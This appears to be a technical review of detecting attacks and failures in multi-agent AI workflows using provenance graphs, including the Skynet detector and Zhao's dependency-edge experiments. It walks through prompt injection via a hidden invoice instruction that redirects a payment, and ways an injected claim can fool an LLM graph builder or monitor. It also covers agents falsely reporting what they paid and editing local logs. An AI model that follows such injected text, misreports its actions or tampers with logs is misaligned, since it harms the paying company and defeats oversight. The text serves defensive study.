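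These settings largely determine what kind of graph a company can build. If message contents are recorded, the trace includes every message that a model received, in order, and each tool result carries the identifier of the call that produced it. That is enough to build the 13-edge graph and to search for matching account numbers. The default settings give the monitor little more than the tree. A company that doesn't want account numbers in its logs could store a keyed hash of each one, so that identical values still match but nobody can read them.

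Traces can also break where one system calls another. Greptime says that an agent and an MCP server produce separate traces, which are unconnected unless both sides pass along a shared trace identifier. OpenTelemetry added conventions for this, but they help only if the server's operator uses them too. Duplicate agent names can also cause problems. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, warns that its agent timeline groups spans by agent name, so it can't distinguish two agents that share one.

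Grafana, another monitoring company, lets developers declare dependencies themselves. *Instrument agent dependencies and workflows* describes a field, `parent_generation_ids`, where the developer lists the earlier model calls that a new call depends on. Similar fields connect workflow steps to earlier steps and to the model calls inside them. If the developer lists no parents, the dependency view shows the model calls as unconnected nodes.

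These edges are declared, in Zhao's terms, and are only as accurate as the developer's code. The code will probably list every earlier call whose output it put into the prompt. That shows what the model received, but the model may have used only part of it. For the payment agent, the code would list both the planner's instructions and the vendor lookup, regardless of which account number the agent then paid.

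The standards are also still changing. Greptime reports that every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for generative AI, which still had "Development" status in May 2026. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, describes a later version that has its own repository and includes operations for planning and memory, but the status hasn't changed. An adapter written for one version may need updating for the next.

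### When a language model builds the graph

Matching identifiers works only for values that agents copy exactly. For other information, a designer can have a language model read the log and identify which step used what. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) does this with GPT-4o, which builds a graph with four kinds of node: user input, observations (whatever the tools returned), decisions (a chosen tool or argument) and intermediate results. Each edge records that the agent extracted a fact, derived something from other information, or invoked a tool. Wang and colleagues first tried nine types of edge, but the extra ones didn't improve detection, and dropping them roughly halved the overhead of building the graph. On their benchmark, building the graph took about 1.1 seconds and 4,400 tokens per task.

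This approach is weak because the graph-building model reads the same injected text as the agent. An attacker could write in the invoice's hidden line that the new account number matches the vendor record. If the model relied on that claim, it would draw an edge from step 6 to step 7, and the attacked run would have the same graph as the benign one. Wang and colleagues say that AgentArmor, an earlier system that also uses a language model to build its graph, has this weakness.

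They consider it impossible to make the builder immune, so their defence allows for its mistakes. The defence compares the builder's graph with a second one made without any tool output. To check where a value came from, the software searches the raw text that the tool returned instead of relying on the builder's account.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel, and an attacker has put a fake flight code, EVIL-123, into a hotel listing. The code isn't in the flight search results, so that search can't have supplied it, whatever the builder's graph shows. The same method would work on the invoice, because the attacker's account number isn't in the vendor record. The builder's graph couldn't support this check, because its node labels are short summaries that leave out exact data.

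This only reduces the problem. If the exact search finds nothing, the software uses a language model to judge whether the value came from that tool, so a model is again reading untrusted text. Exact matching avoids about 60% of the model calls, but the remaining checks still depend on a model's judgment. Wang and colleagues also list the builder's wrong attributions as a known limitation, without saying how common they are.

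The system was designed for a single agent and doesn't follow information from one agent to another. In the invoice assistant, it would have to trace the account number from the reader agent to the planner and then to the payment agent.

### Trusting the log

A graph can only be as accurate as the records it is built from. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant instructions in documents, exploit weaknesses in agents and misuse the tools those agents are allowed to call, but can't forge an agent's identity, alter the records or tamper with the detector. They rely on ordinary system security inside the company to prevent such forgery and tampering.

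How reasonable that is depends on who writes each record. The platform records tool calls, and an agent normally can't change those records. The agent writes its own plans, reasoning notes and reports. In the attacked run, the payment agent might falsely report that it paid the account on file. Nobody would have tampered with the log, but a graph builder that trusted the report would add the missing edge from step 6 to step 7. Edges based on recorded tool inputs and outputs therefore deserve more trust than edges based on an agent's explanation.

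An agent that can run commands might be able to edit a log stored on the same machine. Sending each record straight to a separate system where agents have no write access would make such edits much harder.

A trace also contains little information about authority. According to a TinyFish blog post, OpenTelemetry's conventions identify which agent software ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. A monitor that must distinguish permitted payments from forbidden ones needs to get that information from another source.

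When an outside party runs some of the steps, the company's own security no longer covers the records. Zhang and colleagues expect outside agents to provide evidence through remote attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running, usually with a signature from its hardware. They leave the design of such a system to others. An ordinary A2A exchange doesn't provide this evidence, so the company would need each partner to agree to supply it.

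Attestation can show that the expected software ran and that nobody changed its records afterwards, but not that the software made good decisions. An attested agent can still follow an instruction hidden in a document. If the partner sends no records, the whole subtask becomes a single node in the company's graph, with a request going in and a reply coming out. The company then can't tell from the graph whether the partner's agent did its job or followed an attacker's instructions.

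## What a whole-workflow score can detect that step checks cannot

The main argument for workflow-level detection is that every step of a harmful run can look acceptable on its own. Zhang and colleagues expect skilled attackers to exploit this by spreading a malicious task across several agents. Whether the argument holds depends on what the step check receives. If it gets only basic facts about each step, a little algebra shows that it cannot detect some attacks. If it also gets the outputs of earlier steps, it can often catch the same attacks without a graph.

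### Same steps, different source

In the invoice assistant, each step *i* has a set of attributes *x_i*: the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and the status. Suppose a monitor scores each step separately with some function *f* and adds up the results:

*S(G) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + … + f(x_8)*

The attacked run has the same attributes as the benign run at every step, so the two totals are equal for any *f*, however many recorded attacks it was trained on. Taking the highest step score instead of the sum wouldn't help, and neither would using a model that reads the whole list of step attributes in order, because the two lists are identical.

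A score that uses data-flow edges can separate the runs. Suppose the monitor has records of 1,000 benign payments, and every one drew on the planner's instructions and the vendor lookup. It could score a new payment by how rare its combination of sources is:

*S = −ln[(benign payments with the same sources + 1) / 1,002]*

The benign run scores 0.001, while the attacked run, whose payment draws only on the planner's instructions, scores 6.9. Getting these scores required recording where each payment's inputs came from, but not writing a rule about bank accounts.

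A graph encoder could learn a similar distinction, since a data-flow edge connects step 6 to step 7 only in the benign run. But it has to keep the edge types separate. Step 6 comes just before step 7 in both runs, so a time edge always connects them, and merging the edge types would make the two graphs identical again.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe almost the same attack. An agent fetches an invoice containing an attacker's account, and the payment can go to that account even if the agent takes the right actions in the right order. They call this a data-flow attack. A control-flow attack instead changes which tools the agent uses or when. A plain list of steps would often reveal a control-flow attack, so the case for data-flow edges rests mostly on data-flow attacks. These don't need a hidden instruction either. An invoice that openly lists a false account number could be enough,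 and a filter that searches documents for malicious commands would find nothing.

Still, a payment that draws on an outside document isn't suspicious in itself, since the amount in the benign run also comes from the invoice. Girrens and Wang's system labels data by how far it can be trusted, and rejects any plan in which low-trust data would drive an action that requires higher trust. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. With the checks on, none of the attacks in their test succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because legitimate tasks also needed outside data. A useful monitor would have to accept the amount from the invoice but reject the account number from the same invoice.

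### When a step check receives more context

If the check on step 7 also receives the vendor record, it can compare the two account numbers and stop the payment. This comparison in effect detects that the data-flow edge from step 6 is missing. The advantage therefore comes from information about a value's source, which a monitor can use without scoring the whole graph.

Some step-level guards already try to account for the source of the information behind an action. *StepGuard* (2026) trains guard models to judge an agent's actions one at a time, and its criteria for an unsafe action include reliance on untrusted or compromised information. A guard can apply that criterion only if it has some information about the earlier steps.

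In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) measured how much it helps to look beyond single actions. They define safety drift as a run in which every action is safe in its immediate context but the run as a whole breaks a safety rule. For example, an agent might look up customer records, save them to a working file and email the team a summary that still contains private details. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks and tested several monitors on 72 of the resulting runs, 38 of which broke a rule.

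| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one action at a time | 20 of 38 | 13 of 34 |
| Language model, with the three latest actions | 22 of 38 | 16 of 34 |
| Running record of the whole run | 36 of 38 | 4 of 34 |

The winning monitor, which doesn't use a graph, tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then looks up how often runs in the same task category broke a rule after reaching that state.

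This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The rules that update the monitor's record also produced most of the labels, which favours that monitor over the language models. Task category alone also predicts most of the violations. All 100 communication runs broke a rule, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157 runs did. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without examining a single step, would have caught 97% of violations and flagged 12% of safe runs, which is about as good as the winning monitor's results.

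### Faults that leave the graph unchanged

When the reader agent misreads €1,850 as €8,150, the nodes, their attributes and the edges do not change. Any score based only on those will therefore be the same for the correct run and the faulty one, however sophisticated the encoder is.

The way the designer builds the graph can also hide the relevant difference between runs. Under full history, for example, where each step is linked to every earlier step, the two invoice runs have the same 28 dependency edges.

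In the table, content means the text and values inside the steps, and structure means which steps there are and how they connect.

| Fault | What reveals it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The reader agent misreads the amount | Content | The summary disagrees with the invoice |
| The invoice openly gives a false account number | Structure, or content from two steps | The payment doesn't draw on the vendor record, and the account numbers differ |
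| The invoice hides an instruction to use a false account | Content or structure | The instruction is in the text, and the payment has the wrong source |
| The payment agent skips the vendor lookup | Structure | A step is missing |
| The payment agent repeats the lookup 40 times | Structure | The run is unusually long |
| An agent emails a summary of a confidential file | Both together | The edge shows where the summary came from, and the text shows whether private details remain |
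| The vendor changes banks between the lookup and the payment | Neither | Only a timestamp or version number would show it |
| A thief altered the vendor record last week | Neither | The company needs information from outside the run |

Memory can hide the source of a fault from a graph that covers only one run. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who has an agent store an invoice on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". A graph of Tuesday's run starts with a read from memory, so it shows that the invoice's account number came from storage but not that an attacker supplied it. To detect this, the monitor would have to connect the two runs or store the account number with a label of its origin.

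Zhang and colleagues make a similar division. In their view, many attacks keep familiar actions but change how information flows, while many of the agents' own failures keep the flow and corrupt the content. They also list four regularities of benign runs that a fault may break:

- Agents keep to their roles.
- Outputs come from expected sources, and untrusted material doesn't gain influence over important actions.
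- Prerequisites and handoffs are complete.
- The run doesn't fall into endless retries or loops.

Only the regularity about sources clearly needs data-flow edges to check. A list of steps with agent names would reveal many cases of agents stepping outside their roles, and a simple count would catch most runaway loops. A detector can therefore score well on a mixed benchmark while making little use of dependencies. Some faults also remain hard to detect. On ATBench, Zhang and colleagues' detector missed 33 of 135 runs in which the agents themselves caused the failure, and they note that such runs are among the closest to benign ones.

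### Zhao's test of dependency edges

Zhao asked whether dependency edges help predict which runs will fail when the prediction already uses run size. This comparison is important because run size is easy to record and stuck agents often take more steps.

The test used 3,114 runs from the six public collections for which Zhao had built dependency layers: tau-bench and tau2-bench (database tasks); SWE-agent, SWE-Gym and OpenHands (coding); and one web-browsing collection. Zhao reduced each dependency graph to four numbers, each divided by the number of steps. The table gives these four numbers for the two invoice runs.

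| Feature | What it counts, before division | Benign run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | All dependency edges | 9/8 | 8/8 |
| Depth | Edges in the longest chain | 7/8 | 6/8 |
| Blast | The most later steps that draw directly on one step | 2/8 | 2/8 |
| Audit | The most earlier steps that one step draws on | 2/8 | 2/8 |

The baseline was a logistic regression, a simple linear model that estimated the probability of failure from the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added the four graph features and measured the change in ROC-AUC on runs left out of training, for each of five random splits.

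| Corpus | Run size alone | With dependency features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench | 0.619 | 0.665 | +0.046 |
| SWE-agent | 0.628 | 0.713 | +0.085 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.663 | 0.804 | +0.142 |
| OpenHands | 0.698 | 0.695 | −0.004 |
| tau2-bench | 0.722 | 0.706 | −0.015 |
| Web | 0.765 | 0.756 | −0.009 |

(Zhao computed the gains before rounding.)

The dependency features improved prediction on three corpora and made it slightly worse on the other three, where they are still predictive on their own. On OpenHands, for example, they score 0.694 alone, almost the same as run size, so the two seem to carry much the same information.

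The largest gain, on SWE-Gym, probably comes from dependency features that reflect run size. The risk of failure may follow a curve as the number of steps *n* changes, but a linear model given only *n* can capture only a straight-line effect. When Zhao added 1/*n* and log *n* to the baseline, its score reached 0.827 without dependency information, and adding the dependency features then lowered the score by 0.006.

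SWE-agent's 600 runs come from only 35 tasks, and the agents solved only five of them even once. A model can learn to recognise a task if its runs appear in both the training and test sets. When Zhao kept all runs of each task in the same set, SWE-agent's gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011.

The gain on tau-bench is the most robust. It remains after adding the extra run-size terms and falls to 0.028 when runs of the same task are kept together. But the 95% interval from resampling tasks is −0.005 to +0.100, so the true gain could be zero.

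### Counterfeit graphs

Even a solid gain wouldn't show that it matters which step relied on which, because the model might be using only the number of dependencies. To test this, Zhao built graphs that kept each step's number of dependencies but picked at random which earlier steps it depended on.

In the benign invoice run, step 7 draws on steps 5 and 6. In a counterfeit graph, it still draws on two earlier steps, but they might be the plan and the fetched invoice. There are 18,900 graphs, including the original, in which every step has the same number of sources as in the original. If a predictor works equally well with the counterfeits, its accuracy doesn't come from the particular sources in the original.

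Zhao preregistered the predictions that the original edges would beat these counterfeits, and that they would beat a simple chain, in which each step depends only on the one before it, by more than 0.02 on most corpora. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each kind of graph combined with run size.

| Corpus | Original edges | Counterfeit with same number of sources | Difference | Simple chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
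| tau-bench | 0.665 | 0.654 | +0.011 | 0.618 |
| SWE-agent | 0.713 | 0.710 | +0.003 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.804 | 0.811 | −0.007 | 0.827 |
| OpenHands | 0.695 | 0.693 | +0.002 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench | 0.706 | 0.713 | −0.006 | 0.715 |
| Web | 0.756 | 0.761 | −0.005 | 0.754 |

Both predictions failed. The mean difference from the counterfeits was −0.0003, and no corpus showed a reliable difference after correcting for six tests, one per corpus. The original edges beat the chain by more than 0.02 on only two corpora, and the chain did better on three.

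A chain contains no information about what any step used, but it can still help because its four features are always 1/*n* or 1 − 1/*n*. These give the linear model a nonlinear function of run size, which the baseline lacked. This explains the chain's high score on SWE-Gym.

### Predicting failure in a new corpus

A company that installs a ready-made detector needs it to work on runs unlike those in its training data. Zhao therefore trained the model on five corpora and tested it on the sixth, holding out each corpus in turn.

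Run size did worse than chance on two corpora, scoring 0.436 on tau-bench and 0.359 on SWE-Gym. A score below 0.5 means that the runs the model scored as riskier were more likely to succeed. With the dependency features added, the model stayed above chance on every corpus.

The original edges also outperformed the counterfeit ones in this test, by 0.028 on average and by 0.109 on SWE-Gym. This seemed to show that the particular sources matter after all, at least when a model is applied to new data.

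But when SWE-Gym was the test corpus, the training data still included two other coding corpora. In another preregistered test, Zhao removed every corpus of the same kind as the test corpus. Each score in the table uses both run size and dependency features.

| Test corpus | Original edges | Counterfeit | Original, related corpora removed | Counterfeit, related corpora removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
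| tau-bench | 0.553 | 0.536 | 0.518 | 0.516 |
| SWE-agent | 0.691 | 0.689 | 0.633 | 0.636 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.590 | 0.481 | 0.343 | 0.379 |
| OpenHands | 0.696 | 0.697 | 0.698 | 0.699 |
| tau2-bench | 0.663 | 0.668 | 0.548 | 0.577 |
| Web | 0.643 | 0.594 | – | – |

The web corpus has no relatives to remove. Removing relatives from the other five corpora left the original edges without a reliable lead on any of them. On SWE-Gym, the lead of 0.109 became a deficit of 0.036, which remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

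The simplest explanation is that the model learned something about dependencies in coding runs that didn't carry over to other kinds of work. The smaller training set could also be responsible, because removing the other coding corpora cut SWE-Gym's training data from 2,738 runs to 1,538. Zhao had no control that could separate these explanations.

The results also depend on the choice of model. The dependency features alone stayed above chance on all six corpora with logistic regression, but fell below chance on two with boosted decision trees and on four with a model that fits curves. A company couldn't safely assume from these results that a dependency-based detector would work on its own runs.

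### How far the negative result reaches

Zhao's experiments predict task failure, and none involves an attacker. A coding agent can read all the right files and still write a bad fix, in which case the graph contains no wrong source to detect. The invoice attack works by changing the source of a value, so dependency edges could be much more useful for detecting such attacks than for predicting task failure.

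The four features also leave out most of what a graph contains. Density and audit depend only on how many earlier steps each step draws on. The counterfeits keep those counts the same, so only depth and blast could change with the rewiring. None of the features records that a payment should draw on a vendor lookup. The counts alone would partly reveal the invoice attack, since the payment draws on one earlier step instead of two.

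The edges are approximate, especially on tau-bench, where Zhao's rule draws too many by design. In the coding and web corpora, the typical edge spans only two to four steps, so rewiring has less long-range structure to destroy. The number of agents is also constant within each corpus, so the main experiments provide little evidence about delegation.

Zhao tested one set of graphs whose nodes are agents, taken from planned workflows. Four graph features clearly improved predictions of success or failure in two of eight groups, by 0.095 and 0.070. The test was exploratory, and a planned link between agents doesn't show what a particular step used.

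A model that receives the whole graph might make better use of it. Zhao tested a graph network that handles each edge type separately. On tau-bench, it gained 0.031 with the original dependency edges and lost 0.015 with rewired ones. Across two networks and six corpora, the original edges outperformed rewired ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, this rewiring preserved only the total number of edges, which makes it a weaker test than rewiring that also preserves each step's number of sources. With the simpler model on tau-bench, the original edges led by 0.051 in the weaker test but by only 0.011 in the stronger one.

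### Other studies that scrambled the graph

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a positive result with RUPA, a method that estimates how likely a run is to fail. RUPA measures uncertainty at each step, using signals such as the model's uncertainty over its output words or whether a tool returned an error, then passes it along the edges of a graph.

They tested changes to the graph on runs by one model, MiniMax-M2.7, across three benchmarks:

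| Version of RUPA | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Full graph | 0.718 |
| Half the edges removed | 0.705 |
| Random graph | 0.681 |
| No graph | 0.678 |

The random graph performed hardly better than no graph, so the arrangement of the edges helped. Zhao considers the two results compatible, because a random graph is an easier baseline to beat than a graph that keeps each step's number of sources.

The edges also mean different things in the two studies. RUPA links a step to recent steps when, for example, the agent repeats itself, continues an earlier line of reasoning or responds to an error. Repetition edges have the greatest weight. An agent that keeps repeating an action is probably stuck, and a random graph would hide that. RUPA's gain may therefore come largely from detecting repetition and errors, in which case it wouldn't show that a monitor needs to know which step supplied which value.

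*EDGE* (Zhao, Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) also compares its graph with a random one that has the same number of edges. The nodes are kinds of error, and an edge means that one kind tends to lead to another. The graph helps a language model find further errors after it has found the first. Zhao and colleagues built it from all the labelled runs, including those in the evaluation, which gave it an advantage over the random graph. The graph also doesn't show where a value in a particular run came from.

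*Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) uses a small graph network to identify the agent that caused a failure. Zhao points out that the network scored 74.8 when edges connected only consecutive turns, and 74.2 with added edges between turns by the same agent. The difference is small and comes from single runs, but it suggests that the order of turns supplied much of the useful information.

Security researchers have tested graph detectors on attacks against ordinary computers, using records of which program read or wrote which file. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) introduces a more powerful graph model but finds no clear advantage over simpler methods on three benchmarks. On some of the datasets, detectors gained more from noticing unfamiliar names than from modelling the graph. Agent benchmarks could have similar shortcuts,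 such as a tool that appears only in the attacked runs.

For agent workflows, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the part of their detector that encodes structure lowered recall from 94.8% to 90.6%. That removes a whole set of structural features at once, so it doesn't show whether a step's particular sources matter. None of these studies tests the invoice argument directly. A direct test would take attacked and benign runs with the same steps and score them twice, once with their original data-flow edges and once with fake edges that keep each step's number of sources.

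## Skynet: a detector trained only on benign workflows

Skynet, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, learns to score workflow graphs from benign runs alone. Training uses altered copies of each benign graph, some with harmless changes and some with one small fault. Two neural networks learn to place the harmless copies close to the original and the faulty copies far from it. After training, Skynet flags any workflow that lands far from every cluster of benign ones.

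### Few missed anomalies on a false-alarm budget

Zhang and colleagues treat every run as a draw from one of two unknown distributions, *P_b* for benign runs and *P_a* for anomalous ones. The task is to choose a scoring function *S* and a threshold *η* that

minimise *P(S(G) ≤ η)* when *G* comes from *P_a*,

subject to *P(S(G) > η) ≤ ε* when *G* comes from *P_b*.

The top line is the chance of missing an anomaly, or one minus the recall. The bottom line limits the false positive rate to *ε*. If the invoice company processes 10,000 benign invoices a month and sets *ε* to 1%, it accepts about 100 false alarms a month.

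Skynet cannot compute the top line during training because the training data contains no anomalies. Instead, it learns to separate benign graphs from deliberately damaged copies of them. This helps it detect real anomalies only if real faults change a graph in ways similar to the deliberate damage.

Skynet's training includes no recorded attacks, but it does draw on knowledge of them, which qualifies the claim that Skynet can detect "zero-day" attacks, meaning ones that nobody has recorded yet. Zhang and colleagues chose the types of damage used in training partly because known attacks and failures cause them. They connect prompt injection with agents leaving their roles and using the wrong sources, coordination failures with broken handoffs, and misjudged progress with endless retries. A new attack that affects the graph in some other way might still land far from the benign runs, but the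 training does nothing specific to make that happen.

### The benign runs

The benign runs come from the collection in *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024). In each run, a single agent works in one of three text-based simulators: WebShop (online shopping), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) or ALFWorld (household chores). The agent writes a thought, takes an action such as searching for a product or opening a drawer, reads the result and continues. The collection's expert runs average 4.9 turns in WebShop, 14.4 in ScienceWorld and 10.1 in ALFWorld.

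None of these agents delegates to another agent. Skynet has an edge type for delegation, but it can't learn from this data what a normal handoff between a planner and a worker looks like, which is a serious limitation for a paper about multi-agent systems.

Many of the experts also weren't ordinary language-model agents. For ScienceWorld, a search algorithm found the correct actions, and GPT-4 wrote the reasoning for each one afterwards. WebShop and ALFWorld came with some human demonstrations. Song and colleagues added GPT-4 runs on WebShop that earned a reward above 0.7 out of 1, so some purchases probably matched the request only in part.

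Skynet's benign runs are probably these expert runs. If so, the detector has learned what an efficient demonstration looks like, and an agent that hesitates or takes a detour may look anomalous even when it finishes the task. The paper's false positive rate wouldn't reveal this, because the benign test runs come from the same collection.

Zhang and colleagues say that a company could train the detector on one system and reuse it on others without retraining it for each platform's format. A shared format makes the new graphs readable, but a payment would still be unfamiliar to a detector trained only on shopping, chores and science experiments. The invoice company would probably need to collect several thousand benign runs of its own assistant. The examples below assume it has done so.

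### Harmless rewrites

For each benign graph, Skynet's training software makes a rewritten copy that should still count as benign. It combines three kinds of change at random:

| Kind of rewrite | Example on the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Alter content that doesn't matter | Paraphrase the planner's notes in step 1 |
| Do the same work in a different way | Use an equivalent vendor-search tool in step 6 |
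| Keep only part of the run | Stop after step 5 |

Agents can also do the same work differently by running independent steps in a different order. The invoice run has no independent steps, since each step uses the previous one's output. If the payment agent looked up two vendors, it could do so in either order.

Paraphrasing probably achieves little, because the networks described below receive categories such as "tool call" or "success" and not the text itself.

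Training on shortened runs prepares the detector for workflows that are still in progress, but it may also teach the networks to overlook unfinished delegations, one of the faults they are supposed to detect. A run that stops after step 5 contains a delegation that the payment agent never took up, yet the networks learn to treat this shortened run as equivalent to the complete one.

### Minimal violations

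The software also makes faulty copies, each of which breaks one of the four regularities that Zhang and colleagues identify in benign runs. They call these regularities role, provenance (where information came from), dependency and stability.

| Regularity | How the software breaks it | Example on the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Role | It gives an action to an agent that shouldn't perform it | The reader agent issues the payment in step 7 |
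| Provenance | It makes a step draw on the wrong source | Step 7 takes the account number from step 5 instead of step 6 |
| Dependency | It removes or adds one handoff | The communication edge from step 4 to step 5 disappears |
| Stability | It extends a loop or series of retries | The payment agent repeats the vendor lookup 20 times |

The provenance violation in the table is the invoice attack and produces the same graph, so Skynet could train on this attack before anyone had carried it out, provided that its graphs contain accurate data-flow edges. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they find those edges.

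The violations are meant to be small and realistic, and to break only one regularity each. A network can reject an absurd graph without learning much, but to reject a copy that differs by one edge, it has to learn what that edge means. Breaking only one regularity isn't always possible. Once step 7 no longer uses the vendor record, no step does, and an unused lookup is arguably a dependency fault too.

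Generic methods change graphs at random. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020) drops nodes, adds or removes edges, and hides attributes, by default changing about 20% of the graph. It treats the result as equivalent to the original, assuming that a missing node doesn't change the graph's meaning. In an eight-step invoice run, this would remove one or two steps. If one of them were the vendor lookup, the network would learn that a payment without a lookup is normal, which is a good reason for Skynet to rewrite graphs more carefully.

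Earlier work than Skynet also used altered copies as bad examples. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell photographs from their rotated copies. On a standard set of small-image tests, their mean ROC-AUC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. They also argue that the most effective alterations stay near the normal data without being too close to it. Skynet's contribution is to base the alterations on how agents work.

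### What the two encoders read

A graph encoder is a neural network that turns a graph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Each node starts with numbers that describe it. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of the nodes it shares edges with, so information spreads through the graph. It then combines the numbers from all the nodes into a single embedding. We can treat each workflow's embedding as its coordinates and measure the distance between two workflows.

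Skynet has two graph encoders, which share no parameters:

- The semantic encoder reads each step's role, action type, tool and status, along with the type of each edge. Its embedding is *h(G)*.
- The structural encoder reads how many connections each step has, how far it is from the start and end of the run, which steps come before and after it in the graph, and how concentrated its influence is. Its embedding is *t(G)*.

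The first encoder receives only categories, not the text the agents wrote, despite being called "semantic", so it can't detect that the reader agent has changed €1,850 to €8,150.

The names are also misleading for the invoice attack. The two runs differ only by a missing edge, but the structural encoder may not detect this structural change. Zhang and colleagues define edges as pairs of steps, and a time edge still connects steps 6 and 7. The structural encoder therefore receives the same numbers for both runs unless it counts each type of edge separately. The semantic encoder can distinguish the runs because it receives edge types.

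### The contrastive loss

Skynet's encoders learn by reducing a contrastive loss, a number that is high when they place the graphs badly. The loss compares how close a graph is to its harmless copy with how close it is to other graphs.

Training handles the benign runs in batches of *B*. Take one run *G_i* from a batch, with its rewritten copy *G_i⁺*. The software compares it with a pool *Q_i*, which contains its own violations and the rewritten copies of all the other runs in the batch. In a batch of 64 with one violation for each regularity, the pool has 63 + 4 = 67 graphs. For this run, the semantic encoder's loss is

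*−log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h_i, h(G))/τ) ) ]*

where the sum runs over every graph *G* in *Q_i*. The loss for the batch, *L_sem*, is the average over its runs. The parts work as follows:

- *sim* is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
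- The numerator grows as the run gets closer to its own harmless copy.
- The sum grows as the run gets closer to any graph in the pool.
- The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability of picking the harmless copy out of all the candidates. The loss is zero if that probability is 1, and rises as it falls.
- *τ*, the temperature, controls how much the closest graphs in the pool matter compared with the rest.

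Suppose the benign invoice run has a similarity of 0.9 to its harmless copy, 0.8 to its provenance violation and 0.2 to an unrelated run, and the pool contains only the violation and the unrelated run. With *τ* = 0.5, the three exponentials are 6.05, 4.95 and 1.49, so the fraction is 6.05/12.49 = 0.48 and the loss is 0.73. If further training reduces the similarity to the violation from 0.8 to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.69 and the loss drops to 0.37.

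At the start of this example, the violation receives 77% of the push away from the run, because it is much closer to it than the unrelated run is. With a temperature of *τ* = 0.1, its share would be over 99%. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) reports that an extremely low temperature makes training concentrate on only the nearest one or two examples, which badly reduces performance.

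The loss comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which named it InfoNCE and showed that reducing it raises a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A lower bound doesn't justify Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their encoders keep "exactly" the information that harmless rewrites leave intact.

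The structural encoder has the same loss with *t* in place of *h*, and the two add up to

*L = 0.6·L_sem + 0.4·L_str*

The two encoders share no parameters, so minimising the weighted sum of their losses is the same as minimising each loss separately. The weights affect only how quickly each encoder learns.

Because the pool includes other benign runs, the loss also pushes benign runs away from each other, even if they are almost identical. Zhang and colleagues see this as useful, because it stops an encoder from giving every workflow the same embedding. But Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, argue that it can make anomalies harder to find. If the normal examples spread evenly over the whole space, every anomaly will have a normal example nearby.

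To fix this, they used moderate batch sizes and added rotated images that the network has to keep separate from the originals. The rotated images take up part of the space, so the normal ones may end up closer together. Skynet's violations could help in the same way, in addition to teaching the encoders about particular faults.

### The clusters and the score

After training, Skynet joins the two embeddings into one:

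*z(G) = [h(G); √λ·t(G)]*, with *λ* = 1.2

The squared distance between two workflows is then the squared distance between their semantic embeddings plus 1.2 times the squared distance between their structural embeddings. Skynet uses the 1.2 weight to set the balance between the two encoders.

It then groups the 4,494 training runs into 150 clusters with k-means. This method starts with 150 centres, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its runs, and repeats until little changes. A cluster contains 30 runs on average. The score of a new workflow is its squared distance from the nearest centre:

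*S(G) = min_k ||z(G) − c_k||²*

Here *c_k* is the centre of cluster *k*. Zhang and colleagues use many clusters because good runs can look very different. Their examples include planners with workers, single agents that alternate thought and action, long research tasks, and debates between agents, although their training data includes only single agents.

The following example has two dimensions and three clusters, with centres at (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5). The clusters might stand for ordinary invoices, invoices in a foreign currency and refunds. The threshold is 2.

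| Workflow | Squared distance to (1, 1) | To (5, 1) | To (1, 5) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, at (4.5, 1.5) | 12.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| Y, at (3, 3) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Flagged |

X is close to one of the three centres, so its distance from the other two doesn't matter. Y is in the gap between all three.

With a single cluster, the result would be reversed. If the three groups are the same size, their common centre is at about (2.3, 2.3). Y is close to that point and scores 0.9, while X scores 5.4. A typical foreign-currency invoice at (5, 1) scores 8.9, so the threshold would have to be at least that high to avoid flagging many good runs, and Y would pass.

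*Interpretable Graph-Level Anomaly Detection via Contrast with Normal Prototypes* (2026) also divides normal graphs into clusters, but it compares a new graph with the distribution of a whole cluster. Skynet uses only the distance from the cluster's centre and applies the same threshold to every cluster. Suppose ordinary invoice runs all score below 0.1, while foreign-currency ones vary more and score up to 1.5. A score of 1 would be very odd for an ordinary invoice run, but Skynet would accept it because the threshold is 2.

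Training and scoring also compare embeddings differently. The loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of an embedding, while the score uses squared distance, which also depends on its length. For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a perfect cosine similarity of 1, but the squared distance between them is 4. Unless Skynet rescales all embeddings to the same length, which Zhang and colleagues don't mention, the score depends partly on length, which the loss doesn't directly control.

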